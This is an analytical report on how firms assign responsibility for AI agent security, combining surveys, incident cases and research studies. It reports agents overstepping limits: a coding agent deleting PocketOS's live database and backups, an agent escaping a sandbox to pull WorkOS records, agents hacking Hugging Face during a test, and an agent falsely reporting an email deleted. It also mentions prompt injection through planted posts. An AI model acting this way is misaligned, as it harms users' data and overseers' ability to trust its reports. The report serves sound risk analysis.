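Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 306 CISOs and other security executives in six countries on how they govern AI agents. The research firm Apprize360 ran the survey for Okta, which sells software for managing identities and logins, and finished it in June. One in four respondents treated agents exactly like human users. Another 21% used shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions, and 20% left each agent, case by case, to the team that had deployed it, which is also the team with the most to gain from a quick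 launch.

Cloud security was also divided among several teams. Oracle and KPMG's first 2020 report cites a December 2019 survey in which 18% of organizations had brought the security of their cloud applications under one team, and another 50% had separate teams but planned to merge them. That was thirteen years after EC2 opened, so most firms probably haven't settled on one department for agents yet.

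### Security chiefs and decisions they don't own

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of these organizations, 49% had a chief information security officer (CISO), up from 31% in 2023. Deloitte argues that AI pushes CISOs into decisions that belong to others. For example, a business unit may choose an AI agent and a vendor may change its terms for using data, while the CISO is expected to keep the result safe.

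Only 11% of the technology leaders called legal, compliance and risk staff critical to achieving their objectives. If they also leave these staff out of decisions about agents, the CISO may be the only person left to raise a concern about a contract. This is an inference, and the survey doesn't measure how often CISOs take the blame for others' decisions.

Deloitte advises firms to have one accountable owner for each use of AI. For every significant use, it also recommends a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, and a list of who may approve an agent and who may pause it. The business owner is presumably the accountable one, since Deloitte warns against making the CISO the default owner of business results. At the wholesaler, the support manager would then be accountable for the mailbox agent, and the security team would set limits on its access.

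### Confidence depends on who answers

In March 2026, Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries for Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*. Ninety percent of the executives were confident that their organization could see which AI tools people used, but 52% of the workers had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval. Executives were also more likely than workers to call their organization's AI policies very clear (65% against 43%).

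The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. All of the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52% excludes people who don't use it. The question also covered chatbots and writing assistants, which can leak data but don't necessarily act on a firm's systems. And an executive can be right that the firm sees most of its AI tools even if half the staff have tried an unapproved one.

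Okta's two surveys differ even more from each other. Only 47% of the security executives surveyed in June were confident they could identify all the agents in their organization, compared with the 90% in March. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since finding every agent is harder than having a general view of AI tools. The choice of respondents probably mattered too, because the March group included chief executives and heads of engineering, who may hear about an agent only when it works well.

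A similar gap appeared in the cloud surveys. In 2019, 25% of chief information officers said they fully understood the shared responsibility model, but only 10% of CISOs did. Oracle and KPMG concluded that CISOs were not involved enough in cloud projects. Alternatively, the CISOs may have understood the model better and been more aware of its difficulties. A knowledge test like the one in the 2018 report, with results split by job, could have settled this.

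Dietrich and colleagues surveyed operators, and 149 of 221 agreed that their direct supervisor understood what they did. Operators at government bodies and at firms outside the IT industry were less convinced. That may matter for AI agents, because many of them will be used in sales or finance.

### What counts as an incident

Several surveys asked about harm as well as ownership, but they counted different things:

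| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietrich and colleagues, 2017 | 221 operators | A misconfiguration of their own had led to a security incident | 31% |
| Oracle and KPMG, 2018 | 456 IT and security professionals | Confusion about cloud duties had led to data loss | 23% |
| Oracle and KPMG, 2020 | 750 IT and security professionals | The same | Nearly half |
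| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
| Okta, 2026 | 292 executives | An AI-related security issue or close call in the past year | 58% |

The two Oracle and KPMG figures can hardly describe the same population. Both include any past data loss that respondents blamed on confusion, so the share should rise only as more firms have their first such loss. For it to rise from 23% to nearly half, about a third of the firms without such a loss would have had to suffer one within 18 months, while the original 23% had built up over all the firms' previous years in the cloud. More likely, the second survey reached different kinds of firms, or respondents had become more willing to blame confusion. Both surveys also relied on respondents' own judgment that confusion, rather than carelessness or bad luck, had caused the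 loss.

The figures from the two 2026 agent surveys seem hard to reconcile, though they don't strictly contradict each other. Okta asked about AI-related issues, which include every agent incident but also close calls, and an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot could count too. If both figures described the same firms, only 11% would have had a close call or another AI problem without also having had an agent incident. That seems too low, given how many staff use chatbots.

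The term "incident" may cover quite minor events. In a survey by Zenity (2026), 53% of organizations said their AI agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded their permissions. One of the report's examples is a procurement agent that was supposed to research suppliers but also asked one for a quote. Whether a firm calls this an incident, an annoyance or a useful initiative might depend on which employee had to deal with the supplier.

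Firms may also be unable to tell whether an agent was involved in an incident. In a February 2026 survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, only 26% were very confident they could prove whether an agent had caused an incident, according to Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents* (2026). Baron reports that only 32% of organizations can very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Some of the 47% who reported an agent incident may therefore have been guessing, and other firms may have had one without knowing. Documented cases are better evidence of harm because somebody has traced what the agent did.

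### What survives the sponsors and the samples

Most of these surveys had a sponsor with something to sell. Like Aembit and Zenity, Strata Identity paid for a survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in February and which concluded that systems for managing human identities can't keep up with agents. Oasis Security paid for another, in which 78% of organizations had no formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, according to Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released*. Okta ends both of its reports by recommending its own product for agents. The sponsors may well be right that firms need better tools, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent researchers would be.

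Sponsors can influence answers through the wording of questions. Baron reports that 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, but most agreed only "somewhat", and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. Excessive access was also the most common theme, at 24%, in answers to an open question about respondents' concerns. This result is more convincing because the question didn't suggest an answer. In the 2020 cloud survey, accounts with too many privileges were likewise the most common misconfiguration, which 37% of respondents had found.

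None of the samples was random either. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so Baron's figures can't show that security departments are in charge of agents' access more often than developers are.

The best-supported finding is that firms have no standard department in charge of agents. Baron's respondents worked in IT and security and might be expected to name their own departments too often, but only 28% named security. Even if the true figure were 15 points higher, it would not be a majority. Aembit could benefit from making ownership look divided, but it would have had to distort the answers a great deal to hide a department that most firms had chosen. The security executives in Okta's survey, which a different research firm conducted, also described several competing arrangements.

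Outsiders may therefore struggle to report a problem, as UpGuard did with New York City's transit authority. Someone who notices that a firm's AI agent is leaking customer records might have to contact security, IT, the developers and the business unit before finding someone who can switch it off.

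## Agent failures in companies: incident reports and tests

Published incident reports and controlled tests cover far fewer firms than surveys of agent incidents do, but unlike the surveys, they often show step by step what went wrong in an individual incident.

### Cyera's collection of incidents

In May 2026, Cyera, which sells data security software, published *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). The study began with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents since September 2023, taken from incident databases, the press and online discussions, and found 344 that were relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed a company's live systems without any attacker.

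Halamish and Tokarev count 137 cases of real damage, such as lost data or money, but the numbers in their text and their chart differ:

| Type of damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted service | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Deletion makes up about half of the damage either way. The counts for the other categories are less reliable. Halamish and Tokarev give the number of data exposures as 22 in one place and 18 in another. They also list 59 cases of poor access control, and their three main categories add up to more than 188, so they must have counted some cases twice or included cases from outside the 188.

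A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, cleaned and grouped the reports, and people then reviewed the results. Some of the examples are debatable. In one, a Sears customer service chatbot exposed 3.7 million customer records, apparently because the database behind it was open to anyone, a cloud storage problem that predates AI agents.

Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favors dramatic cases. A firm soon notices that its database is gone, but it may never notice that an agent has entered a wrong price in 40 supplier records. Deletion accounts for about half of the reported damage, but probably a smaller share of all the damage agents do.

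They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to firms letting coding agents act unattended, which seems plausible, but more users and more press attention would have a similar effect. Their first recommendation is to require human approval before an agent does anything irreversible. They think this would have prevented most of the deletions, but they didn't test it.

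### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder's account, by Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
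2. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
3. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete live data.
4. The agent sent Railway a single delete command, and Railway's programming interface carried it out immediately without asking for confirmation.
5. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

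The next morning, customers came to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

At least one company could have broken the chain at each step:

| Step | Who could have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | Cursor or PocketOS, by requiring approval. Anthropic, by training the model to ask first |
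| It found a token | PocketOS, by keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it |
| The token allowed too much | PocketOS, by choosing a narrower one. Railway, by making narrower ones the obvious choice |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Railway, by delaying deletion or asking for confirmation |
| The backups went too | Railway, by protecting them from the same command. PocketOS, by keeping its own copy elsewhere |

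Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway. PocketOS was using an expensive model, and its project rules and Cursor's own instructions prohibited destructive actions unless a user requested them. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice to a model and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits. This seems right, but it also applies to PocketOS, which had left a powerful token where the agent could reach it. sungkhum raised the case on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and another customer replied that anyone who didn't keep a live key "in a random file" should be fine.

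Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious and that the "path of least resistance" led to a token with too much access. Datadog used the same phrase for the long-lived keys that come with cloud AI services. A token limited to the test environment would have saved the database, but one limited to the live project might not have, because these limits mainly restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there.

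Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but not when a program deleted one through the interface. Another customer had lost a volume through the interface on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

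Within days of Crane's public complaint, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the interface for all customers. It also recovered the PocketOS database, presumably from the off-site copies it keeps for disasters. Railway's documentation had already described the danger, and one customer's loss had not been enough to prompt the change. This fits the claim that vendors change unsafe defaults only when those defaults hurt their own business. The speed of the change suggests that Railway was the least-cost avoider, at least for the missing delay.

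When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action.

The case also shows how errors can enter the databases that Halamish and Tokarev used. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry labeled as AI-generated, lists "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery. It also files the car-rental software company under real estate.

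### Amazon's dispute over its own agent

In December 2025, Amazon had an outage involving Kiro, its own coding agent. According to PC Gamer, the Financial Times' sources said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. One source called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed the AWS interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson said that Kiro, the coding tool,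 asks for authorization by default before it acts.

Both accounts could be true, since the permissions allowed the agent to delete the environment and the agent may have chosen to do so. Amazon argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool, but an ordinary tool would have deleted the environment only if someone had told it to.

Amazon had also pointed to a misconfiguration after the Capital One theft, but that mistake was a customer's. This time the user was an Amazon employee, so Amazon was responsible whichever account is right. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Dietrich and colleagues' study of system operators recommended a similar measure.

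### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anybody could read and change its whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million access tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to other companies' services. Visitors didn't have to log in to get this access (Fortune, 2026).

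Moltbook used Supabase, a database hosting service. Websites built on Supabase can safely show visitors an access key if the owner sets rules for which records each user may see. Moltbook had not set these rules, so anyone with the key could access all the records. The Power Apps portals had exposed data in much the same way.

Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code, though the agents on the site did not cause the exposure. The founder was responsible for checking the code, but Wiz suggests that AI coding tools could turn on the protective rules by default.

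The exposure could also have harmed other firms' agents, because an outsider could edit any post and insert hidden instructions for the agents that read it. Even an owner who had configured an agent carefully had no control over Moltbook's settings.

Wiz reported the problem late on January 31, and Moltbook closed the last exposed tables about three hours later, after several rounds of fixes. New York City's transit authority had taken about two weeks to close its Power Apps portal. Wiz could send a direct message to Moltbook's maintainer, which probably helped.

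### An outsider's agent at WorkOS

An AI agent can harm a firm that hasn't deployed one. WorkOS sells login systems to other software companies. In October 2026, an agent collected customer records from a tool that WorkOS's sales staff used to look up accounts. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher had been testing the agent, and it escaped from its isolated environment.

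WorkOS found four weaknesses in its own protection. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool's programming interface, which accepted a predictable password meant only for software development. Nothing limited how fast a visitor could request records. The agent first got in on October 25, but WorkOS didn't notice until October 30, after an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then, the agent had taken records in bulk.

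The records included business contacts, account histories and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations. The researcher came forward after WorkOS announced the incident and said they had deleted the data without sharing it. An independent forensics firm confirmed that the researcher's evidence matched WorkOS's logs, but those logs can't prove that the researcher deleted every copy.

WorkOS had already moved most of its other internal tools to a new platform, but the sales tool was still running on the old one, which lacked the new platform's safeguards. This resembles Datadog's finding that safer settings reach new servers much sooner than old ones, except that WorkOS had to move each tool itself.

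The researcher was responsible for containing the agent and WorkOS for protecting the tool, and both failed. An agent owner inside WorkOS couldn't have prevented the escape, because the agent belonged to somebody else. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) points out that nobody has publicly explained how the agent got out. WorkOS has since blocked internet access to all its internal tools and begun testing its systems with the same agent software.

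### Larger cases in 2026

Human Resources Director's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* (2026) reported a more serious escape in July. The startup was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. William Anderson (2026) writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents coordinated the attack, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the case is a poor guide to how often ordinary office agents will attack other firms. But as at WorkOS, the victim had no control over the agents.

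The largest reported deletion in a company's ordinary work came in October, when an agent reportedly erased the final cut of an upcoming season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports the loss of "hundreds of days" of production work and a postponed premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. If the reports are right, the agent, like the one at PocketOS, chose to delete something and had the access to do it.

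### What agents did under observation

Companies investigate an agent failure after the damage is done and may want to protect their reputations, while researchers running a test can watch the agent from the start and keep complete records.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to mislead a group of agents. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a chat channel and its own rented computer. The agents could run any command on these computers and rewrite their own instructions.

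In one of the eleven main cases, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to delete a confidential email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email setup without the owner's agreement and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still recoverable. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded an entire email conversation that contained it.

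Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the lost email setup. They consider the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the developers whose agent software allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open and conclude that current designs make responsibility hard to assign or enforce.

Even if a company names someone to own an agent and check its work, that person would need records that didn't come from the agent, because the agent can mislead them by wrongly reporting success.

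The study can't show how often such failures occur, because the participants were looking for them and wrote up the most interesting ones. Several attacks failed. The agents had far more access than the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, so a firm that followed that advice should have fewer of these problems.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests from 2025 in which a team at IBM Research tried to break into proprietary agent products. One product helped programmers fix bugs, and the other let customers build their own agents. In both tests, the team could run its own commands on the computers that hosted the agents. Most of the underlying weaknesses were familiar from older software, such as filters that missed dangerous commands and poor separation from other systems.

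The developers had relied on others for much of the security. The first team said that users who called on the agent were "consenting to any and all actions" it performed. But an attacker could give the agent instructions that the user could not see, so the user had no fair chance to refuse. The team also assumed that its existing cloud systems were secure enough because they had safely hosted ordinary applications. The designers of the second product expected customers to add their own safeguards before deploying an agent.

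Two tests can't establish how common these assumptions are.

### Naming a safety lead among agents

Agents working in teams can also leave a safety duty to somebody else. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that groups of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why and tried several remedies.

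In one task, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

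With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, but only 1 and 5 points with the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and were less likely to fix a danger they found if it lay outside their own part of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher on average. That gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

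The gap didn't reliably close when agents reviewed one another's work, or when every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though the results were uneven with two models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably.

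The results were less clear for a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles. The lead and the specification together were again the most reliable remedy, but with one model they only partly closed the gap. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference.

This experiment can't show that appointing a safety lead would also work in a company's human departments, even though the idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on people, including studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

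The agents in each team were copies of the same Claude model and shared a goal. None had a budget to defend or a bonus that depended on an early launch, and the safety lead could simply change the other programmers' files. If the wholesaler's security manager wanted to restrict a sales agent, the sales director might object and take the matter to the chief executive. A human lead may also be on vacation or responsible for 30 other systems.

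The experiment also measured how agents balanced safety against cost in a short project, not whether they kept permissions up to date for years. The result is most useful to firms that run teams of agents, because they can name one agent as safety lead and check whether the work improves. For human departments, it is at most a reason to test whether an agent owner with real authority does better than a committee.

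### Four kinds of failure

The incidents involve wrong settings, excess permissions, product flaws and harmful agent actions that nobody requested and no attacker induced. Several of these can contribute to the same loss.

| Case | Wrong setting | Excess permission | Product flaw | Agent's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Token in a readable file | Token that could delete live data | Arguably the immediate deletion | Deleting the volume |
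| Amazon | None reported | Engineer's role | None reported | Deleting the environment, according to the Financial Times' sources |
| Moltbook | No rules on who could read the data | None reported | None reported | None |
| WorkOS | Public interface and weak password | None reported | None reported | Apparently, leaving the test environment |
| Swedish TV show | None reported | Possibly access to the server | None reported | Deleting the season, reportedly |
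| *Agents of Chaos*, lost email setup | None | Unrestricted commands | No tool for deleting one email | Resetting the whole setup |
| IBM's two tests | Poor separation from other systems | Access to internal systems | Weak command filters | None. The testers induced the actions |

Railway's immediate deletion is hard to classify. Its interface worked as documented, so Railway could call the loss a customer's mistake, as Microsoft first did with Power Apps. But Railway's own website had stronger safeguards for the same action, which suggests that the company knew of a safer design.

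Wrong settings, excess permissions and product flaws have clear precedents in the Alteryx, Capital One and Ivanti cases. Prompt injection is a newer kind of product flaw.

Cloud and SaaS offer no clear precedent for an agent deciding on its own to delete data. Ordinary programs have deleted the wrong data, and Capital One limited how many servers one badly written rule could affect, but a person had written those instructions. At PocketOS nobody had written an instruction to delete, and the agent looked for another token when its access was not enough. A closer precedent is an employee who goes beyond their instructions, though the agent took nine seconds and an employee would probably have been slower.

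For a firm that deploys an agent, this new kind of failure depends heavily on an old one, giving software too much access. The agents at PocketOS and, if the reports are right, at Amazon could do damage only because they had access to live systems. A firm can remove that access without knowing why an agent might misuse it. The victims of an outsider's agent can't do this. WorkOS couldn't limit what the researcher's agent was allowed to do elsewhere, but it could have closed its own tool to the internet.

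## Forecasts: what the earlier record predicts for agents

Most firms haven't used AI agents long enough to show a pattern, so predictions of how agents will fail have to rely partly on experience with cloud, phones and SaaS. In the best-known forecast from those years, Gartner (2015) predicted: "Through 2020, 95 percent of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault."

### How 95% became 99%

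Gartner repeated the forecast for years with new dates and numbers. In August 2018, Gartner (2018) extended it through 2022, raised the share to "at least 95 percent" and blamed "the organization". Gartner's 2018 review of cloud access security brokers put the share at 99% or more through 2023, according to Computerworld's *Securing cloud now top priority*. *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019), an article on Gartner's website, gave the version that security writers still quote: "Through 2025, 99% of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault."

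Neither the 2015 announcement nor Panetta's article contains data or defines a failure. Gartner reasoned in 2015 that providers' flaws had caused few of the incidents at firms using the cloud, and that inexperienced customers could easily spread bad practices in the cloud. Its analyst Jay Heiser thought that worry about providers was distracting firms from organizing their own security, according to Solutions Review's *95 Percent of Future Cloud Security Failures Will Be the Customer's Fault*. The forecast was therefore partly advice, and the advice was sensible.

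Others came to treat the forecast as a measurement. CIS offered to help its readers avoid "becoming one of those statistics", although Gartner had published a prediction, not a count. Netwrix's *Cloud Security Risks and Concerns in 2018* (2018) supported the forecast with the security company's own survey, in which respondents held employees responsible for 58% of breaches in 2017. But 58% is far from Gartner's 95%, and the respondents were blaming employees rather than outsiders, while the forecast was about whether customers or cloud providers would be at fault.

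Nobody seems to have tested the forecast properly. The closest thing to a test is Google Cloud's data on how intruders got into some of its customers' systems in the second half of 2025. The intruders used flaws in other companies' software in 44.5% of cases, weak or missing credentials in 27.2%, misconfigurations in 21% and exposed interfaces in 4.9%. If customers are responsible for all four, their share is almost 98%. But criminals exploited one of the software flaws within about 48 hours of its announcement, and it is hard to call a firm negligent for not having installed the fix by then.

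Google's investigators also reported that, in 21% of incidents across all cloud and SaaS platforms, the intruder came in through a trusted third party, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts. If the third parties were at fault in these cases, customers were at fault in at most 79% of all incidents, but that share could have been much higher if customers were to blame for connecting them.

### A share that depends on the contract

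Under a shared responsibility model, the customer manages settings, accounts and data, so failures in them are the customer's almost by definition. The provider is responsible only for flaws in its own systems, and large providers seem to have few serious ones. In Security Boulevard's *Use Cloud Securely* (2022), Anton Chuvakin, a former industry analyst, called the forecast that customers would be at fault for 99% of cloud security failures a "truism". He had pointed out in Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021) that the customers' share could fall below 99% with an incompetent provider and might rise to 99.99% with a better one.

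The share of failures that customers cause can change even when customers are no more or less careful. Suppose a provider's customers suffer 100 failures a year, 95 through their own settings and 5 through the provider's flaws. If the provider fixes four of its five flaws, the customers' share rises from 95% to 99%. If it instead introduces a safer default that prevents 50 of the customers' failures, their share falls to 90%.

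We therefore can't tell from the forecast whether customers were careless or whether the provider could have prevented the failures more cheaply. The Snowflake thefts would count as about 165 customer failures and no provider failures, even though Snowflake could have required a second login factor for everyone. If AI agent vendors' contracts left permissions to the customer, a similar forecast for agents would be just as safe to make and just as uninformative.

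### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

Two other predictions on Gartner's 2015 list were easier to check, and both overestimated how quickly firms would adopt new technology. The first was that half of all enterprises with more than 1,000 users would use cloud access security brokers by 2018. In its 2018 review, Gartner put actual use among large enterprises below 20% and predicted 60% by 2022. The second was that autonomous software agents outside human control would take part in 5% of all economic transactions by 2020, and nothing like that happened.

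Two forecasts about AI agents have deadlines at the end of 2026. In *Predictions 2026*, the research firm Forrester expected an agent deployment to cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals. The PocketOS deletion may count as the breach, since Forrester's explanation also mentions harm to the integrity or availability of data. The dismissals are harder to check because companies seldom announce why somebody left. Forrester scheduled a mid-year review for July 17, in a webinar that outsiders could buy for $300.

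Experian made the other forecast, that agents could overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Agents Could Overtake Human Error as Leading Cause of Data Breaches* (2026). The forecast is hard to refute because Experian said only that this "could" happen. It would also be hard to classify the PocketOS case as agent or human error, because a person had left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

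In late 2024, Gartner predicted that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches would be traced to abuse of AI agents by outsiders or malicious insiders, as reported in Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024). In June 2026, Gartner (2026) kept the figure and the deadline but attributed the breaches to poor management of machine identities and of the policies that control them. Gartner did not explain in either version how an investigator would decide that a breach came through an agent.

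Gartner's (2026) April forecast is better because it includes starting points. Gartner expects the share of firms' generative AI applications with at least five minor security incidents a year to rise from 9% in 2025 to 25% by 2028, and the share with a major incident to rise from 3% to 15% between 2025 and 2029. A survey could check both figures if it used Gartner's definitions of "minor" and "major", which the announcement leaves out.

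### The argument from precedent

The argument that agents will repeat the history of the cloud has three premises: buyers gain control of a powerful service, the service comes with permissive settings, and firms start using it before they decide who will look after it. If these hold, early losses should come mainly from settings and permissions, not from flaws in the service.

The first premise is only partly true of agents. The wholesaler can decide which records its mailbox agent may open and whether the agent may send replies, much as it decides who may read a storage bucket. But it can't control how the model will interpret a strange email. The wholesaler may control even less when the agent comes ready-made in a SaaS product.

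The second premise has better support. Many agents reach data and tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard created by Anthropic. Gartner's Aaron Lord says that its designers put interoperability, ease of use and flexibility first, so security mistakes can appear in ordinary use. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* says that when researchers reported structural problems in MCP, Anthropic at first replied that secure implementation was up to developers. PointGuard sells AI security products and bases this account on press reports, but the reply it describes resembles Microsoft's first answer about Power Apps. Some defaults have been restrictive, however. In the cloud, S3 buckets were private from the start, and Amazon says its Kiro agent asks for authorization by default.

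The survey evidence on the third premise is mixed. Most firms can name a department in charge of agents' access, but many individual agents still have no defined owner.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may be true only for a while. On Google's cloud, the share of break-ins through misconfiguration fell from 29.4% in the first half of 2025 to 21% in the second. Google thinks its safer defaults may have pushed attackers toward software flaws. One year of data from one provider can't prove this, but it suggests settings matter most before vendors tighten them.

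### Where agents differ from the cloud

Unlike a storage bucket, an agent chooses its actions. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a valid identity and legitimate access to Salesforce and email that sends customer records to the wrong person. The job might require all of that access, so there may be no wrong setting to find, and the cloud record offers little guidance on such a loss.

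An agent's behavior can also change when its vendor updates the model. Suppose the wholesaler tests its mailbox agent on 500 old emails in January and finds no leaks. If the vendor replaces the model in March, those results may no longer apply, even though the wholesaler has changed no settings. The difference from SaaS is one of degree, since SaaS vendors have always changed their products without asking each customer. But an administrator can read about a new sharing option in the release notes, while even the vendor may not know how a new model will treat an unusual request.

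Customers also have no complete fix for prompt injection. Lord's announcement advises firms against letting an agent combine access to sensitive data, reading untrusted content and communicating with outsiders in the same process, which it calls a "no-go zone". The wholesaler's mailbox agent does all three. The firm could have an employee send the replies, which would make a leak less likely but give up much of the saving.

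Speed may be the greatest difference. An open storage bucket can sit for years before anyone misuses it, which gives its owner time to find the mistake, whereas the PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds. An agent can also compound its first mistake by acting on it, according to Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing technology company Starkey, in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

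Backups help less when an agent has made many changes. SiliconANGLE's analysts describe an agent that edits a customer record, changes what the customer is entitled to, triggers a payment and sends a message. Some of these actions may be right and others wrong. Restoring yesterday's database would erase the right changes along with the wrong ones and would not reverse the payment.

### Limits that don't depend on the agent's intentions

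The best reply to these objections is that a firm can limit the damage without predicting what an agent will do. If an agent can't delete live data, it doesn't matter whether a hidden instruction, a model update or a bad guess led it to try. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions also limits the damage regardless of the cause, including when a customer's own employee makes the deletion.

Such limits have to account for speed. If the wholesaler lets its agent issue refunds of up to $50, the agent could issue 1,000 of them in an hour and lose $50,000 without breaking the rule. A daily limit of $2,000 on total refunds would cap each day's loss, whatever the cause.

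The reply has gaps, though. A support agent needs to send messages to be useful, and a message sent to the wrong customer can't be taken back. A fraud agent needs broad access. Limits also work only as well as the software that enforces them. TechTarget reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got out of its test environment through an internet connection that the testers hadn't intended to provide. That was a familiar kind of mistake, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A firm could set every permission correctly and still suffer a loss from such an exploit, although those tests involved hacking tasks and not office work.

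The earlier record is therefore a better guide to the size of losses than to their causes. Agents will fail in ways that cloud storage never did, but how much a firm loses will often depend on access that somebody could have restricted.

### Six predictions for the end of 2028

| Prediction | Closest precedent | Strength | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access that the task didn't need contributes to most serious losses that firms' own agents cause | Capital One's firewall role | Strong | Investigators find it in fewer than half of the cases |
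| Thieves steal access tokens from one agent vendor and reach data at 100 or more of its customers | Salesloft Drift | Strong | No such theft occurs |
| When a vendor makes a setting safer only for new agents, most older ones still lack it a year later | AWS's metadata service | Strong | Most older agents have the safer setting within a year |
| Vendors tighten most unsafe defaults after a public loss, not before | Power Apps, Snowflake and Railway | Moderate | Most changes come before any public loss |
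| Firms that block or delay irreversible actions have fewer severe losses than similar firms, though not fewer incidents | Railway's delay on its website | Moderate | Severe losses are equally common at both |
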